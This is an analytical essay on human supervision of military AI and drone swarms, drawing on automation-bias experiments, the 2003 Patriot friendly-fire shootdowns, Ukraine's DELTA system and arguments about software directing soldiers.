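Reliable software makes people more prone to this bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more such errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Failing to check reliable software is partly reasonable. Someone who has checked 200 labels without finding a mistake has learned that checking rarely finds one, and may not check the next label.

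People can also reject a machine's correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

Even a supervisor who distrusts the software can stop paying attention and miss a mistake when nothing has happened for hours. In laboratory tests of watchkeeping, people usually miss more rare signals the longer they watch. The crews of the Patriot, an American air defence system, had this problem during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. About 60 Patriot units faced nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. If the missiles had been spread evenly, each unit would have faced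 one every 200 days. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls a general asking how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Supervisors' skill at identifying targets fades gradually without practice. A person who identifies vehicles from the air every day gets good at it, but the practice stops once software does the identifying. The supervisor then needs the skill only when the software is wrong, which is often in hard cases. The unit may not notice the decline, because its results stay good as long as the software is right. New recruits may never learn the skill. For swarms, this is a reasonable expectation and not yet a finding, because few people have supervised armed swarms long enough to lose much skill.

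Even an alert, sceptical and skilled supervisor needs grounds for disagreeing with the machine. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot crews saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon for "missile" does not show how uncertain the identification was or which measurements it was based on. A swarm's operator has the same difficulty if the screen lists "armoured vehicle" without the picture, the time it was taken or the software's alternative identifications.

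### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment described here on this problem in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

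Each participant completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, they had ten or seven seconds for each picture, and some features were partly or completely hidden. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. These variations made eight conditions, and a ninth offered no advice.

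Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate varied with their AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain the peak as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

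These percentages count changes to right and wrong answers alike, so they are not error rates. If a low rate simply meant aversion to AI, the people who knew most about AI would be the most averse. The results for participants who had done badly in practice support the researchers' explanation better. In that group, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

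Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so many may have had good reason to defer to an adviser with "extensive testing and training". The upper end of the curve is uncertain too, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

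The experiment is good evidence that the cadets and civilians differed, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. However, AI background did not predict errors in their statistical model, which counts against an explanation based on knowledge of AI. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right against the civilians' 52 per cent, though a gap remains after the model adjusts for this. The civilians had taken part in 2022, and AI tools became much more common over the next three years.

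Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure appears to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it probably greatly overstates how often they overruled a correct machine.

Both experiments may understate the problem for drone supervisors. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a supervisor who receives a labelled target sees the machine's answer first. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to show what happens after hours of watching. The experiments could measure errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, but not errors of omission, where people miss something because the machine gave no alert.

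### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. The Tornado did not respond to an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard.

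The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry named eight contributory factors, several of which concerned the crew's knowledge and training. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the known Iraqi threat. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

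The Patriot crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked a wide picture of the airspace. The identity check failed because the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers the query, had a fault its crew did not know about, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. The remaining factors were the rules of engagement, flight route planning, and misleading instructions for aircraft without a working transponder.

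The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and concluded that the crew had followed procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both inquiries can be right about the fault, but the British one better explains why a broken transponder was enough to kill two people.

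Commanders then tried to give themselves a second check before the Patriot fired. Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, says they left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, according to Hawley, and the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The order had changed the default from holding fire to firing unless someone intervened, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

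According to Central Command's account in a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, a battery's crew mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence headquarters. Staff there accepted the mistake and also designated the aircraft's path as a missile track.

Trust in the software and a lack of other information explain the Tornado case well. Boredom may have contributed, but the British board did not list it. The crews had received too little training in spotting false alarms, and the inquiries do not show that they had lost an old skill. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he was not a neutral observer, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the largely automatic operation, the displays and the training to trust the software.

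The Patriot crews believed a missile was about to hit them or the people they were protecting, whereas a supervisor whose drones are hunting vehicles can often wait safely for better information. The Patriot cases therefore show how a person can fail to question a machine, but not how often drone supervisors would do so.

### When many drones make one mistake

A strange movement by a single drone can warn its operator of a fault. This warning is harder to use with a swarm, because drones in a swarm often move for reasons the supervisor cannot see. Suppose four of twelve drones leave their search areas and gather over a barn. They may have found a tank, be relaying messages for other drones, or be following one drone that has misjudged its position. Because the movement could be harmless, the supervisor may wait too long to intervene. Intervening is also risky, and Verbruggen warned that repeated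 orders can scatter a group that would have recovered by itself.

When several drones make the same mistake, it can also look well confirmed. Suppose the software mistakes one farm vehicle in 20 for an armoured vehicle. If three drones made their mistakes independently, all three would be wrong about the same farm vehicle only once in 8,000 cases (20 × 20 × 20). But drones that run the same software and see a vehicle from a similar angle are likely to make the same mistake. In the worst case, all three are wrong once in 20 cases, and the supervisor can't tell from the message "confirmed by three drones" which error rate applies.

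Running different software on each drone helps only if the drones judge independently. If one drone reports a tank and the others repeat its report, the supervisor still has only one piece of evidence. The screen should therefore show which drones detected the object themselves and which only received the report.

### What happens to 1,000 targets

Suppose a swarm's software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. Without a supervisor, the drones would attack all of them. If a supervisor approves every correct target and rejects half of the wrong ones, the drones still attack 25 wrong targets out of 975. The share of wrong targets falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

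Real supervisors also reject some correct targets. The table shows how this changes the result.

| Wrong targets caught | Correct targets rejected | Wrong attacks | Correct targets lost | Mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | No supervisor | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50% | 0% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 50% | 2% | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 50% | 10% | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| 80% | 20% | 10 | 190 | 200 |

A supervisor who catches half of the wrong targets prevents 25 wrong attacks. If the supervisor also rejects more than 25 of the 950 correct targets (about 2.6 per cent), there are more mistakes in total than there would be without a supervisor. The supervisor in the last row lets through the fewest wrong attacks but has the most mistakes in total.

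But a wrong attack is worse than a lost target, because nobody can undo it. Suppose a commander considers one wrong attack as bad as ten lost targets. The supervisor who catches half and rejects 10 per cent then prevents harm equal to 250 lost targets but loses 95, a net benefit of 155. The stricter supervisor in the last row prevents harm equal to 400 but loses 190, a net benefit of 210. If a wrong attack counts as only two lost targets, both supervisors do more harm than good. Someone has to choose this weighting, and a single accuracy figure for the supervisor does not show that choice.

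These figures could also give organisations a reason to discourage objections. The supervisor who rejects 10 per cent of correct targets makes 120 rejections, of which 95 are mistaken. A commander who reviewed the record would find that about four in five objections had been wrong, and might tell the supervisor to object less. Better software would make objections even harder to defend. If it proposed only ten wrong targets in 1,000, the same supervisor would catch five of them and reject 99 correct ones, so 95 per cent of the objections would be mistaken.

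The Patriot's record in Iraq shows that a rare mistake can still make up a large share of attacks. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in some 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But they engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, so two of their eleven targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly.

The machine can also make the same error repeatedly. If all 50 wrong targets are the same model of tractor, a supervisor who is fooled by one will probably be fooled by most of them. A supervisor who catches half on average could then stop all 50 in one campaign and none in the next, so a commander has to be prepared for 50 wrong attacks even though the average is 25. But if the supervisor recognises the tractor once and can block that type of target for the whole swarm, that one decision could prevent dozens of wrong attacks.

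### Which remedies would help

Training soldiers on the software's failures addresses a weakness the British board identified. Instructors could insert false targets into exercises, then show trainees which ones they missed and explain what misled the software. The cadets' results are consistent with such training helping but do not prove it. But if instructors score only the false targets caught, trainees will learn to reject too many targets. Trainees may also be too suspicious in combat if one target in five is false in training but only one in twenty is false in combat. Exercises should therefore also count the correct targets that trainees reject and include long stretches without software errors.

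Showing supervisors the machine's uncertainty could tell them where to look. The cadets responded to information about reliability, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. However, participants were told only about the adviser's general reliability, not how certain it was about each aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

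Marking uncertain targets helps supervisors catch errors if the marked targets include most of the wrong ones. At 15 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 targets takes more than four hours, while reviewing only 200 marked as uncertain takes 50 minutes. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong and the 200 include 40 of them, this works well. If the 200 include only ten, the other 40 receive less scrutiny than before because the software gave them high confidence. Errors shared across the swarm are likely to have high confidence, since every drone with the same software would report the same wrong label.

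Independent evidence is more promising, because it can expose a mistake the machine has made with high confidence. The British board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. For a drone supervisor, this evidence might be a report from troops nearby or a picture from a different kind of sensor. Another drone with the same software would add much less. The supervisor could also judge the picture before seeing the machine's label, as participants in the aircraft experiments did, though this takes time. Independent safeguards can fail too. The Tornado did not reply to the identity check because of a fault, and the missing reply looked like evidence of an enemy.

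Waiting longer before firing by default can allow time for a mistake to become apparent. The British board concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But had the object been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. Delay makes more sense for drones circling over a road than for soldiers under apparent attack. How the delay ends also matters, as the loss of the F/A-18 shows. Commanders had created a pause, but the order that ended it also removed the last approval. A separate command to fire would have prevented the misunderstanding.

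Giving each person fewer drones leaves more time for each target and makes it easier to keep track of what every drone is doing. It does not help a supervisor who has no picture to check, and it may make boredom worse if the remaining drones seldom find anything. The eight factors in the Tornado inquiry did not include overload, so having fewer targets might not have saved that aircraft. Fewer drones would help most where supervisors have useful evidence but no time to look at it. None of the experiments described here tests these remedies on people supervising armed swarms.

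### How people do without the software

People also attack the wrong targets when they do the identifying themselves. On 17 April 2002, two American F-16 pilots killed four Canadian soldiers and injured eight. Investigators blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline and a breach of the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (2002). On 23 March 2003, the day after the loss of the Tornado, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of U.S. Marines in Iraq. Investigators cited poor communications and a changed battle plan, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on what they knew, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004).

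It is fairer to compare a supervised swarm with pilots working without the software than with a human who makes no mistakes. If the software picks 50 wrong targets among 1,000 and its supervisor catches half of them, the swarm will attack 25. That is an improvement if the pilots would attack 40 wrong targets, but worse if they would attack only ten. A fair test would give both the same targets, information and time, and count the correct targets they miss as well as the wrong ones they attack.

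Such a comparison would also have to count the Patriot's successes. The Defense Science Board judged that it had stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board called this a substantial success but still recommended more operator involvement and control. Both conclusions make sense, because the crews needed fast automation against real missiles and a better way to recognise false ones.

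Human error can be hard to separate from machine error. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 in December 2024, several problems contributed, some of them systemic, so replacing one tired operator would not have removed them all. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes crews and equipment under stress after Houthi forces in Yemen responded earlier than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles.

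A whole-system comparison must also include the number of attacks. Suppose pilots attack 100 targets a day with an error rate of 5 per cent, while a supervised swarm attacks 1,000 with an error rate of 2.6 per cent. The pilots make five wrong attacks a day and the swarm makes 26, about five times as many, even though its error rate is about half theirs. An army that needed all 1,000 attacks might reasonably prefer the swarm. If it needed only 100, using the swarm for those alone would reduce the expected number of wrong attacks from five to 2.6.

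## When software directs the soldier

A person who supervises drones gives the software a goal and checks what it does. Software can also direct soldiers. It works out which drones should launch, when and from where, and soldiers drive, carry and load according to that plan.

Whether these soldiers are the software's subordinates depends on whether subordination is defined formally or practically. Formal subordination is a legal relation in which one person has authority to command another, who can face punishment for disobeying. Practical subordination depends on who or what determines a soldier's next action and how much real chance the soldier has to do something else.

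### Whether a machine can give an order

Under the wording of American military rules, a machine cannot hold command or issue an order. An earlier edition of the U.S. Army's *AR 600-20, Army Command Policy* reserves command for members of the armed forces who hold a military grade and are eligible to command. It excludes even civilians, except the President. Software has no grade, so it could not become a commander even if it did all of a commander's paperwork.

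A lawful order also has to come from a person. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010), a competent authority must issue the order, meaning "a person authorized by applicable law to give such an order". Its words must express a specific mandate to do or not do something, and the mandate must relate to a military duty. A line on a screen that reads "load four drones by 18:40" could meet the requirements for wording and duty, but it is an order only if a person with authority issued it.

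That person need not deliver the order personally. *United States v. Bartell* concerned a general's order that somebody else had signed "By Direction". The court noted that the phrase left open whether the signer was supposed to issue the order or merely pass on the general's. The guilty plea still stood because, by entering it, the accused had admitted that the signer had the power to sign. Software that delivers a task chosen by an officer resembles a clerk who passes on the general's order. If the software chooses the task and sends it before any officer has seen it, nobody has yet given that order.

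A commander can fill this gap by ordering the unit to carry out whatever tasks appear on the screen. A soldier who then ignores a task disobeys the commander. The offence would probably not be wilful disobedience of a superior officer. Judge Ryan, quoting the manual for American courts-martial, explains that this offence requires a command directed specifically to the subordinate, and that breaches of standing orders fall under other rules.

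Article 92 of the military code is the more likely basis for a charge. Lawfare explains that the article treats general orders separately from other orders. Only the President, certain cabinet members and senior commanders can issue general orders, according to the Department of Defense, so a captain's standing order would not be one. *UCMJ Article 92*, from the unofficial guide Honest MOS, lists maximum confinement of two years for violating a general order, six months for failing to obey a specific order and three months for negligent dereliction of duty.

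These rules all assume that people decide what an order requires. A court would have to decide how far a standing order covers a task no officer has seen. Courts in other countries would apply their own military law.

### A shift with a launch team

Software can direct soldiers in practice without having legal authority over them. It can assign their next task, as a taxi app sends a driver to a passenger. A swarm can set the pace of their work, since returning drones need fresh batteries however tired the crew is. Software can also be a soldier's only source of information about the battle, which leaves the soldier with nothing to check a task against.

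Suppose a sergeant, a driver and a loader serve an attack swarm from a truck. Their commander has ordered them to carry out the tasks shown on a tablet unless they have a good reason not to. Each task specifies a place, a number of drones and a launch time, but no target. The team needs four minutes to prepare each drone.

At 18:00, the tablet shows a clearing 20 minutes away and a launch of four drones at 18:40. The team would arrive at 18:20 and finish loading at 18:36. On the way, the driver thinks a bridge looks too weak for the truck. The driver can refuse to cross and easily justify the refusal, because anyone can inspect the bridge. A 15-minute detour would delay the launch by 11 minutes, and the target might have gone by then.

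Suppose the bridge turns out to be sound and the drones leave on time. At 18:50, after the swarm has lost several drones, the tablet shows four more launches from the same clearing at 19:05. The team has 15 minutes to do 16 minutes of work. The software has calculated when the swarm needs the drones, but it has no data on how fast people can load. The loader could refuse to hurry, and the drones would be only a minute late. But this refusal is harder to defend than the driver's, because skipping one safety check usually does no harm.

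The sergeant's more serious objection is that by 19:05 the team will have spent 45 minutes in one clearing, perhaps long enough for the enemy to trace the first launch. If the team drives for 20 minutes and then loads, the drones will be ready at 19:26, 21 minutes late. The software may give the task to another team in the meantime, and that team may be in more danger. The sergeant can't tell, because the tablet doesn't show where the other teams are.

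Suppose the sergeant moves the team anyway and another crew launches the four drones. At 21:00, the tablet shows six drones to launch at 21:30. The loader has heard on the radio that villagers are leaving by a road to the north and wonders whether the drones will search it, but refusing to load them would mean acting on a suspicion. The sergeant can call the duty officer, but if nobody answers within six minutes, the team has to start loading or miss the launch. American military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so soldiers disobey at their own risk unless the order is plainly criminal, and nothing about an order to launch six drones at 21:30 looks criminal.

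Refusals may also count against the team later. The tablet assigned the team 14 drones that evening. If the team launched ten on time and the unit ranks teams by the share of assigned drones they launch on time, the team scores 71 per cent, and the ranking doesn't show that the sergeant had a good reason for moving. The commander could make refusal easier by having the tablet show the search area, allowing for loading time in the schedule and letting the sergeant enter a reason that counts in the ranking.

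### Centaurs and minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many soldiers to end up in a similar position. The two philosophers are replying to Scharre, who used the centaur, with its human head and horse's body, to describe people directing machines. One of his examples is an American gun system that can shoot down rockets and shells by itself but waits for a person to authorise each engagement. The minotaur has a bull's head on a human body. In a minotaur team, AI sets the goals and people do the physical work.

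Sparrow and Henschke start from the observation that machines have had much more trouble with seeing, moving about and handling objects, which children do easily, than with chess and mathematics, which early AI researchers considered the great challenges. They add that AI is advancing faster than robotics. An army that puts machines where they work best will therefore automate choosing targets before it automates carrying shells. They think the success of drones has hidden how hard physical tasks are for robots, because a drone in the air has fewer obstacles to avoid and nothing to pick up. Mud, forests and city streets are much harder for a robot.

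They also argue that an army can act before its enemy does if it lets computers allocate targets. They therefore expect minotaur teams to defeat centaur teams, which would give other armies a reason to adopt the same model. The table shows how they expect machines and people to divide the work.

| Area | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery | Identify, track and rank targets, and perhaps aim and fire | Move, set up and load the weapons |
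| Infantry | Detect threats and set objectives | Cross difficult ground, clear buildings and build defences |
| Warships | Choose routes, run air defences and rank targets | Load and maintain weapons and service engines |
| Supplies | Decide what goes where | Collect and pack the goods |

Their best evidence comes from civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers which goods to collect and where they are. It also chooses storage locations to save time, so workers could not find the goods without it. Software increasingly sets lorry drivers' routes too, while sensors report their speed and may trigger automatic penalties. These examples show that software can direct large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence that this would work in combat, because a warehouse company controls its own building and has no enemy jamming its network.

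Sparrow and Henschke also explain how software's advice could turn into command without a change in the law. They imagine infantry whose headsets mark threats and suggest objectives. If the software is usually right and draws on sensors the soldiers can't see, a soldier who ignores it may endanger everyone nearby. The software's advice would then gain "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". They think an AI general is possible in the long run. AI can learn to win war games by playing them repeatedly, but to train a general, the simulations would have to represent real units and terrain much more accurately.

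The two philosophers even count the people who load and repair an "autonomous" weapon as the body of a minotaur. That description fits the launch team, but it makes the category very broad, since it also covers a mechanic who services the weapon on a human foreman's schedule. The label is more useful when software determines what the person does next.

Sparrow and Henschke see a moral case for minotaur teams, in which machines direct humans, because faster identification of targets could reduce friendly fire and expose fewer soldiers to the enemy. They consider objections based on Kant's principle that nobody should treat people merely as means, and on the republican opposition to arbitrary power. They answer that human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. But someone who enlisted to serve under officers has not obviously agreed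 to serve under software, so the appeal to consent works better for future recruits than for people already in uniform. Sparrow and Henschke still feel there would be something wrong with a machine sending people to their deaths. They add that anyone who objects to machines giving people orders can hardly accept machines that kill people.

Sparrow and Henschke's prediction that minotaurs will win has the least support. They base it on reasoning about speed and on AI's success in games, and they cite no trial pitting the two kinds of team against each other. Robots can also do some work on the ground if people steer them, as in the Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv. The force in that assault was closer to a centaur, although Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs in that kind of fighting.

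### How DELTA distributes work in Ukraine

Ukraine's DELTA is a well-documented example of military software that helps distribute work. It connects a shared digital map to programs for drone video, messages and planning. Germany is set to be the first NATO country to use it, though without access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*).

One of the programs, Target Hub, lets units create, rank and assign targets. It also shows which targets someone is already handling, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*. Ukraine's 8th Corps tested it in two months of combat and compared it to an online taxi service, Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* reports. A scout enters a target, DELTA lists the available units that could hit it,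 and one of them receives a command to strike. The corps claims this takes minutes, while written reports and approvals sometimes took up to three days. Three days was the slowest case under the old system, so the time usually saved is probably smaller.

Accounts differ on how much the software decides. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* quotes The New York Times as writing that the system "distributes the targets to thousands of reconnaissance and attack drones". But the newspaper's own example, in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, gives a person a larger role. A duty officer entered a Russian soldier's coordinates, and the software put a marker on the map for every unit nearby. Three attack drones took off within minutes. When the first missed, the officer sent the location and a video to drone teams from two other units.

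James Andreasen, a U.S. Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the mission supporting Ukraine, describes a similar division of work in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. AI marks a possible vehicle in a drone's video, a person classifies it and publishes it on the map, and a local commander can then engage it. Commanders set the priorities, boundaries and restrictions. Andreasen is not neutral, because he wants the U.S. Army to adopt DELTA, but his account agrees with the newspaper's example.

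An officer in a hurry might always pick the first unit on Target Hub's list, in which case the software would in effect assign the task. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to record how often officers choose a different unit.

Mission Control, another DELTA program, keeps a record that can affect what crews choose to do. Crews enter their drone type, launch point, route and task, according to Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026). The data flow automatically into a ranking called ePoints, in which units earn points for verified kills and the best get priority access to new equipment. UNN's *Mission Control for drone management in DELTA is being launched* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, promised monthly ratings and decisions "without manual mode and intuition". A crew can still decline a doubtful target,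 but it then gives up the chance to earn points and perhaps to get better drones.

### Faster work and a shared map

The evidence that software speeds up soldiers' work is fairly good. According to the Times report quoted by NV, DELTA has cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from about 20 minutes to between three and five. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports 105,798 recorded hits in January 2026 and 200,218 in June, including enemy drones shot down. Mission Control spread to every corps during the first months of that period, according to UNN's *In two months, the Defense Forces deployed a unified drone control system*, so the increase doesn't measure how much faster anyone worked. Some of it may reflect better records, and units had a reason to report every hit.

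Faster targeting can increase the pressure on people who do physical work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an American Army corps that used the Maven Smart System and 20 people to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. But targeting software doesn't help anyone fit a battery faster, so armies that want to strike all the extra targets need more loaders or have to hurry the ones they have.

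A Ukrainian system for cargo drones is a similar case to the launch team. The operator marks an area, software calculates the routes, and the drones take off one after another, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month. People have to load the cargo, so a faster system probably means more work on the ground. The OFFSET swarm also needed people on the ground to keep it running. Neither example shows software setting a crew's pace minute by minute.

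DELTA also affects what soldiers know. Baryshnikov writes in *Враг на ладони* that Ukrainian soldiers can follow the battlefield on a phone in real time. Andreasen explains that a symbol on the map can carry a picture, the time, the source and the name of the person who reported it, and that users can message that person directly. This gives a crew more information for checking a task than coordinates alone would.

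The map has gaps, however. Andreasen cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's figure that DELTA's AI identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles visible in the video it processes. A crew that looked only at the markers would not know about the other 30 per cent unless a person had spotted them. Andreasen also warns that an old coordinate or a weak identification can send a drone to the wrong place.

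Designers of such displays have to leave out some information to avoid overwhelming people. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Tharrett, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2020) describes an American project for special forces that aimed to give the right information to the right person at the right time. Whoever judges which information is right for a soldier in the field also decides what that soldier will not see.

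### The Pentagon's agent network

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced its Agent Network, which is meant for commanders. Its "agents" are programs that carry out tasks for a user. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

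This assurance leaves open who checks the options the commander never sees. If the agents find ten possible responses and present three, the commander makes a real choice, but the software has already rejected the other seven. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action and speed up coordination that people now do by hand. The agents might therefore also affect the work of soldiers far below the commander.

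An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many Defense Department offices were starting to deploy agents (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The official said that tracking each agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. These comments were about agents across the department, so they are a reason to doubt that people will check all the agents' output, but not evidence that Agent Network has failed.

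The table separates the forms of direction that exist from those that remain predictions.

| Form | Status |
|---|---|
| Software delivers a task that a person has assigned | Documented in Ukraine |
| Software lists units or options and a person chooses | Documented in Ukraine, announced in the United States |
| Software assigns tasks and no person approves them | Documented in civilian work, only predicted for combat units |
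| Software speeds up the work of targeting staff and drone crews | Documented, mostly by armed forces and governments |
| A swarm's needs dictate a crew's pace | Predicted, with partial support from field trials |
| Soldiers rely on software for much of what they know | Documented in Ukraine |
| Soldiers know the battle only through software | Predicted |
| AI commands soldiers as an officer would | Predicted |

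### Aims, advice and human staffs

One objection to calling these soldiers subordinates of software is that commanders still set the aims. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing". Sparrow and Henschke accept much of this objection, admitting that their contrast between minotaurs and centaurs is overdrawn and that the answer depends on who counts as part of the team. The three soldiers and their tablet look like a minotaur, but if the team includes the officer who chose the search area, it looks more like a centaur. The objection is a good reply to the idea that machines run the army, but it changes little for the loader, who still gets every task from the tablet.

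*A New Way of War* (Montingelli, 2022) quotes Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who argue that military judgment includes command intentions, rules of engagement and moral leadership, which narrow AI cannot automate. They conclude that AI will make people more vital to military power. This may be true of the people at the top who set goals and limits, but an army could depend more on a general's judgment while giving its loaders less room to use their own.

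Soldiers can also refuse software's advice, and some do. Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final attack by hand because they hit more often that way than with automatic tracking. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice when they could check it. The pilots and cadets could see what they were judging, but a loader who is given a launch time and no target has nothing to check the task against, so the option to refuse is much less useful.

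The hardest objection to answer is that human staffs already direct soldiers who cannot see the whole plan. An artillery crew can spend a whole war firing at coordinates without seeing a target. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* even treats unequal information as a pillar of mission command, in which commanders explain their intent and let subordinates decide how to carry it out. A loader might therefore know no more if a human staff replaced the software.

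One advantage of a human staff is that a soldier can ask an officer to justify an order, and the officer may realise while explaining it that the order no longer makes sense. The launch team loses this if nobody answers the sergeant's call. But software can also make orders easier to question. A drone crew that can open the picture behind a DELTA marker and message the person who reported it has more chance to object than an artillery crew with a list of coordinates from a human staff.

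## Jobs, units and training around drone swarms

The sergeant, driver and loader with the tablet are only part of the staff behind an attack swarm. Other people plan the mission, repair the drones, keep the radio links working and study the footage. When software takes over the flying, an army needs fewer pilots, but many of the others have as much work as before, and some have more.

### Who does what

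In a small unit, one soldier may do several of the jobs in this table. The last column is an inference from the tasks.

| Job | Main work | Work grows mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| Mission commander | Chooses the aim, the limits and the acceptable risks | Missions |
| Planner | Turns the aim into areas, times and lost-contact settings | Missions and changes to them |
| Supervisor | Watches the swarm and approves or stops strikes | Possible targets and faults |
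| Launch and recovery crew | Transports, arms, launches and collects drones | Flights |
| Maintainer | Repairs damage and replaces parts | Flights and types of drone |
| Software and radio specialists | Update the software and keep the links working | Types of drone and enemy jamming |
| Intelligence analyst | Compares camera images with other information | Images and possible targets |
| Legal adviser | Advises the commander on whether an attack is lawful | New kinds of mission and doubtful targets |

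As drones become able to fly themselves, the work of steering them by hand shrinks the most. Soldiers may also spend less time aiming individual cameras, but the unit still has to review the images. Ten drones that each film for half an hour produce five hours of video, and either an analyst watches it or the unit relies on what the software flags.

The planner's job could also become smaller. The Pentagon is running a competition worth up to $100 million for software that would let one operator direct many kinds of unmanned vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Commanders would state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want in plain language, without menus or programming. Someone would still have to decide what those limits are, so the software would reduce the work of entering instructions more than the work of deciding on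 them.

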